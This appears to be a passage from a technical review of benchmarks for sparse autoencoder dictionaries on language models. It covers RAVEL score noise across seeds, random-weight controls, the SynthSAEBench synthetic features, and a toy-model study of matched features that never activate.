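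These figures apply to two particular dictionaries. A comparison of training methods also has to allow for random variation between training runs. In one configuration that Vafaii and colleagues trained with five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.9 for the disentangle score, 1.8 for cause and 2.1 for isolation. In their best configurations, it was 0.2 to 0.5 for the disentangle score. By Chanin's formula, two methods with one training run each would need to differ by roughly 1 to 3.5 points for the difference to be distinguishable from this variation. The gain of 10 to 15 points from a higher L0 is well above that threshold, as is BeFOND's lead of about 8 points over BatchTopK. The differences of up to 1.5 points between Gemma Scope widths at similar L0 are not clearly above it.

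### Telling dictionaries apart

Chanin also trained new dictionaries and scored them at many points during training. Four were deliberately different: two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with 50 or 100 active features per token. For each test, Chanin divided the spread in scores between these four dictionaries by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes and 2.6 for the RAVEL disentangle score. It was about 1 or lower for RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, so using them to pick the better dictionary from a single checkpoint would be close to guessing.

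SCR and TPP failed a more basic check. With 500 features removed, both scores got worse as training went on, as if training damaged the dictionary. Chanin recommends against using either. Karvonen and colleagues relied partly on SCR to find that wide dictionaries isolate concepts worse, so the evidence for that finding is weaker.

For the harder comparison, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested reconstructions each training step included. Chanin then split the variation in each score into differences between variants, seeds and checkpoints. Differences between variants accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in only 7 of 34 scores. Four of these scores measured basic properties such as reconstruction, two were versions of sae-probes, and one was the RAVEL disentangle score, at 25 percent.

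The evidence for RAVEL is weaker than that figure suggests. The 20 percent threshold comes from a simulation that treats all checkpoints as independent, but checkpoints from the same run share a random seed. Seeds account for another 26 percent of the variation in the RAVEL score. Averaging over three seeds leaves about a third of this, so seed differences alone would make the variants appear to account for about 9 percent of the variation. The variants' observed share is 2.9 times as large, but with four variants and three runs each, a ratio that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The best variant by RAVEL also changed with the seed, and the rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.20.

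So RAVEL can separate dictionaries that differ a lot, but probably not close variants of one design, which researchers often need to compare. *C²R* (2026), for example, adds a term to the training loss that reduces feature splitting and absorption, and reports that the resulting BatchTopK SAEs do about as well on RAVEL as ordinary ones. Less absorption should raise the score, but noise could hide a small gain, or even a small loss.

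### Dictionaries that should fail

A useful test gives a low score to a dictionary that has learned nothing. Chanin made two such dictionaries from the 16k Gemma Scope SAE. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions, so every feature was active on the right tokens but wrote the wrong direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original SAE.

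| Dictionary | Sparse probing | Autointerp | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.8 | 79.0 | 69.7 |
| Shuffled decoder | 85.7 | 79.0 | 29.0 |
| Random weights | 74.4 | 69.4 | 29.1 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the sparse probing or autointerp scores, because both tests use only the encoder's activations. On RAVEL, both broken dictionaries scored 40 points below the original.

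However, this is an easy test for RAVEL to pass. SAEBench inserts the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the error, and both broken dictionaries reconstruct badly. Their scores are far below the 50 that an empty swap would get, so the model had probably lost most of its information about the city. The low scores show that RAVEL detects useless reconstructions, but not whether it would detect a dictionary that reconstructs well without containing the model's own features.

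In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used harder controls. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. One control froze the decoder directions, another froze the encoder weights, and a third let the decoder directions move but kept each at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The controls scored close to the fully trained SAEs on RAVEL (73 against 72), autointerp (87 against 90) and sparse probing (69 against 72).

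Random directions may do so well because there are so many of them. The dictionary has 32 times as many directions as the hidden vector has dimensions, and the mask can select any number of them, so some combination can produce almost any change. The control with the cosine limit is also not completely random. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still turn each direction considerably towards a useful one. Even so, a RAVEL score in the low 70s is not good evidence that a dictionary has found the directions the model uses.

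### Data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a test on a real model cannot check directly whether a dictionary has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the model with a program that builds hidden vectors from features they chose themselves. The standard version, released in February 2026, has 16,384 features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions. It builds each vector in four steps:

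1. It draws which features are active. The commonest feature has a probability of 40 percent and the rarest 0.05 percent, and some features tend to occur together.
2. It gives each active feature a size, on average between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and at most one of the features under the same parent can be active at once. A child's size also grows with its parent's.
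4. It multiplies each direction by its feature's size and adds up the results, together with a constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active in a vector. The authors estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The recommended dictionary width is 4,096, a quarter of the number of true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer features than the model does. The small width makes the task harder, since an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by blending true features that it has no room to store separately.

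Because the true features are known, the benchmark can compare the SAE's dictionary with them directly. One measure pairs SAE features with true features one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarities between their directions. The other treats each SAE feature as a detector for its closest true feature and computes an F1 score, which is high when the SAE feature is active whenever the true feature is present and inactive otherwise.

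Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the hidden vectors best but did poorly on both measures of feature quality. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the vectors poorly but had the best features, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the same vectors reached 0.97, so the vectors contained enough information for a higher score.

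Matching pursuit repeatedly picks the feature that best fits what remains of the hidden vector and subtracts its contribution. Suppose the hidden vector is (1, 0.4), made of a feature along (1, 0), which the dictionary has, and one along (0, 1), which it lacks. The dictionary also has a feature along (0.6, 0.8), which is absent from this vector. The method picks (1, 0) first, leaving (0, 0.4). It then picks (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 0.32, which reduces the squared error from 0.16 to about 0.06 but adds an absent feature to the code.

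Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to check whether overlap between features was responsible. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more, and the other SAEs reconstructed worse. Matching pursuit reconstructed better, but its features got worse. Like matching pursuit, BeFOND infers its features in steps. It has the best RAVEL scores, but SAEBench's RAVEL score rewards good reconstruction. Running BeFOND on SynthSAEBench would help show whether its lead comes from better features.

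Korznikov and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the dictionary had exactly as many features as the data, 3,200 in 100 dimensions, so no failure could be due to the dictionary being too small. With realistic differences in how common the features were, three of four kinds of SAE found only 7 to 9 percent of them while explaining 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, a top-k SAE, found 43 percent. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common.

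Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound, because an SAE that fails on data where every feature is a linear direction is unlikely to work on a real model. That holds only if the synthetic data are easier than real hidden vectors in every way that matters. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of overlap or depth of hierarchy for a language model, and a wrong guess could make the synthetic data harder than real hidden vectors. But the benchmark's rankings agree with what researchers see on real models, where Matryoshka SAEs also tend to do well despite their worse reconstruction.

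To check the other tests, the SAEBench audit trained 35 SAEs on these data and computed the rank correlation between each SAE's test score and how well its directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores correlated fairly well with this match, at 0.49 to 0.87, on concepts that the dictionaries had room for. TPP had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 features removed and −0.64 with 500, and it gave a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. RAVEL needs a model that answers questions, so it could not be checked this way, and whether truer features earn a higher RAVEL score is still unknown.

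### Matching directions that never activate

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) combined known features with interventions in a toy model. The model compresses 32 input features into 8 numbers and is trained to recover the features from those numbers. Each feature is zero 95 percent of the time, and the training loss weights some more heavily than others. The trained model represented 22 of the features and dropped the 10 least important.

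Bal trained two top-k SAEs with 128 features each on the 8-number vectors, a good one that kept 4 features active and a deliberately poor one that kept 13. He matched each of the 22 true features with the SAE feature whose direction had the highest cosine, ignoring sign. For each true feature, he then gave the model inputs containing only that feature, set the matched SAE feature to zero and measured how the output changed.

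In the first run, removal had no effect for 2 of the 22 pairs in the good SAE and 17 of the 22 in the poor one, because the matched SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present. The paper reports only one of those 17 pairs as above the usual cosine threshold of 0.90. Yet according to the abstract, up to 77 percent of the features that passed this threshold had no effect, and 77 percent is 17 out of all 22 pairs. SAEs with 13 active features had matched an average of 11 percent of the true features at that threshold.

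Bal then repeated the experiment with stricter control of numerical randomness:

| | Good SAE (4 active) | Poor SAE (13 active) |
|---|---|---|
| True features matched with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched features that were never active | 2 | 3 |

The rate for the poor SAE is therefore 17 percent of matched features, not 77. Bal treats the rerun as a robustness check and is right that the qualitative finding passed it. But the share of true features that the poor SAE matched rose from about 11 to 82 percent, so the result depends heavily on the training run, and each column of the table comes from a single run.

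All five failures have the same cause. The toy model stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned only one direction for each line. Its encoder produces only positive activations, so the SAE feature is active for one member of the pair and never for the other. The comparison ignored the sign, so it counted the SAE feature as a match for both. Keeping the sign would remove the false matches.

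The same geometry would affect an interchange intervention. Suppose a model stored France and Japan in opposite directions and the SAE had only the France direction. Replacing this feature's value on Paris with its value on Tokyo would set it to zero, which removes France without adding Japan. The intervention would add Japan only if other features reconstructed it. In the toy model, Bal could still raise the missing feature's output by forcing the shared SAE feature to a negative value, but an interchange intervention never does this, because no input produces a negative activation.

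The toy model doesn't show how often this happens in a language model. It has to fit 22 features into 8 dimensions, so storing them in opposite pairs is efficient. A language model's hidden vector can have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many nearly perpendicular directions. The toy model also only copies its inputs, so it has no intermediate variables, such as the country a city is in.

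Bal's one check on a real model was small. Of 83 concepts, only 7 matched a feature in Bloom's GPT-2 small dictionary, even after he lowered the threshold to 0.5, and one of those 7 features was never active on its concept. The 95 percent interval for the share of matched features that are never active on their concepts runs from below 1 percent to about 58 percent. He also estimated each concept's direction from only 16 prompts, which he calls the weakest link. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, possibly because the estimated directions were poor.

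### Why a dictionary might score low

A low score for SAE features in an interchange test has at least five possible explanations, and different controls can separate them:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No set of features carries the variable separately | The same mask on other dictionaries, including random ones | Another dictionary does much better |
| Many features share the variable | Scores for masks of different sizes | The score is low for small sets and rises only with very large ones |
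| The variable is in the reconstruction error | DAS restricted to the SAE's reconstruction | DAS works on the full vector but fails on the reconstruction |
| Training did not find the best mask | More examples, more steps and several seeds | The score keeps rising with training |
| The model has no such variable | DAS on the full vector | DAS fails as well |

DAS restricted to the reconstruction would be especially informative. It learns a subspace $W$ as usual but takes the change from the SAE's reconstructions of the two inputs:

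$$h' = x_b + W^\top W\,(\hat{x}_s - \hat{x}_b)$$

The source's reconstruction error cannot enter $h'$. If the score matches ordinary DAS, the reconstruction contains the variable, and the fault is in the features or the mask. A limited search found no study that has run this control.

Less direct evidence shows that the error matters to the model. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error of Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into a part that a linear function of the hidden vector can predict and a remainder. Restoring either part improved the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to the part's size. Because the experiment measured predictions on ordinary text, it doesn't show whether the error contains a particular variable such as the country.

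On RAVEL, the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues tied with trained ones, but the MIB comparison with neurons did not include random controls. *From Directions to Regions* reports that MFA beat SAE features by up to 15 points on MIB's multiple-choice task. This is not conclusive evidence against the SAE, because some dictionaries may be easier than others to search with only 110 training examples.

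The mask has had less scrutiny. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for good training settings, and they expect that all of their tasks have room for improvement. Chanin's reruns show that the mask's disentangle score in SAEBench hardly depends on the seed, but the scores would also be stable if training always stopped too early. Training the mask for longer would settle whether it does, and so would adding the directions that DAS learned to the dictionary and retraining the mask. If the mask still scored low with those directions available, it would have failed to find a solution known to be present.

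Spreading a variable over many features should lower the score mainly when some of those features are rarely active in the mask's training data. A larger training set would reduce that problem, and plotting the score against the number of selected features would show whether a few features carry most of the variable. Hoang and colleagues counted thousands of features selected for a city's country but did not measure how much of the effect a small subset would have kept.

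SAE features could score low because the model doesn't use the variable being tested, and researchers have routinely checked for this. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) emphasises that an algorithm is only a hypothesis about the model until someone verifies it. The usual check is DAS, which succeeded for country and continent in GPT-2 small and for the answer letter in the larger models, so a missing variable cannot explain low SAE scores in those cases. For the carry in Gemma, DAS did no better than swapping the whole vector. Mueller and colleagues describe the evidence for that variable as weak at best, though they hope that more complex feature spaces will do better. Any such attempt would also need a randomly initialised model as a control, since a flexible enough map can find a carry where there is none.
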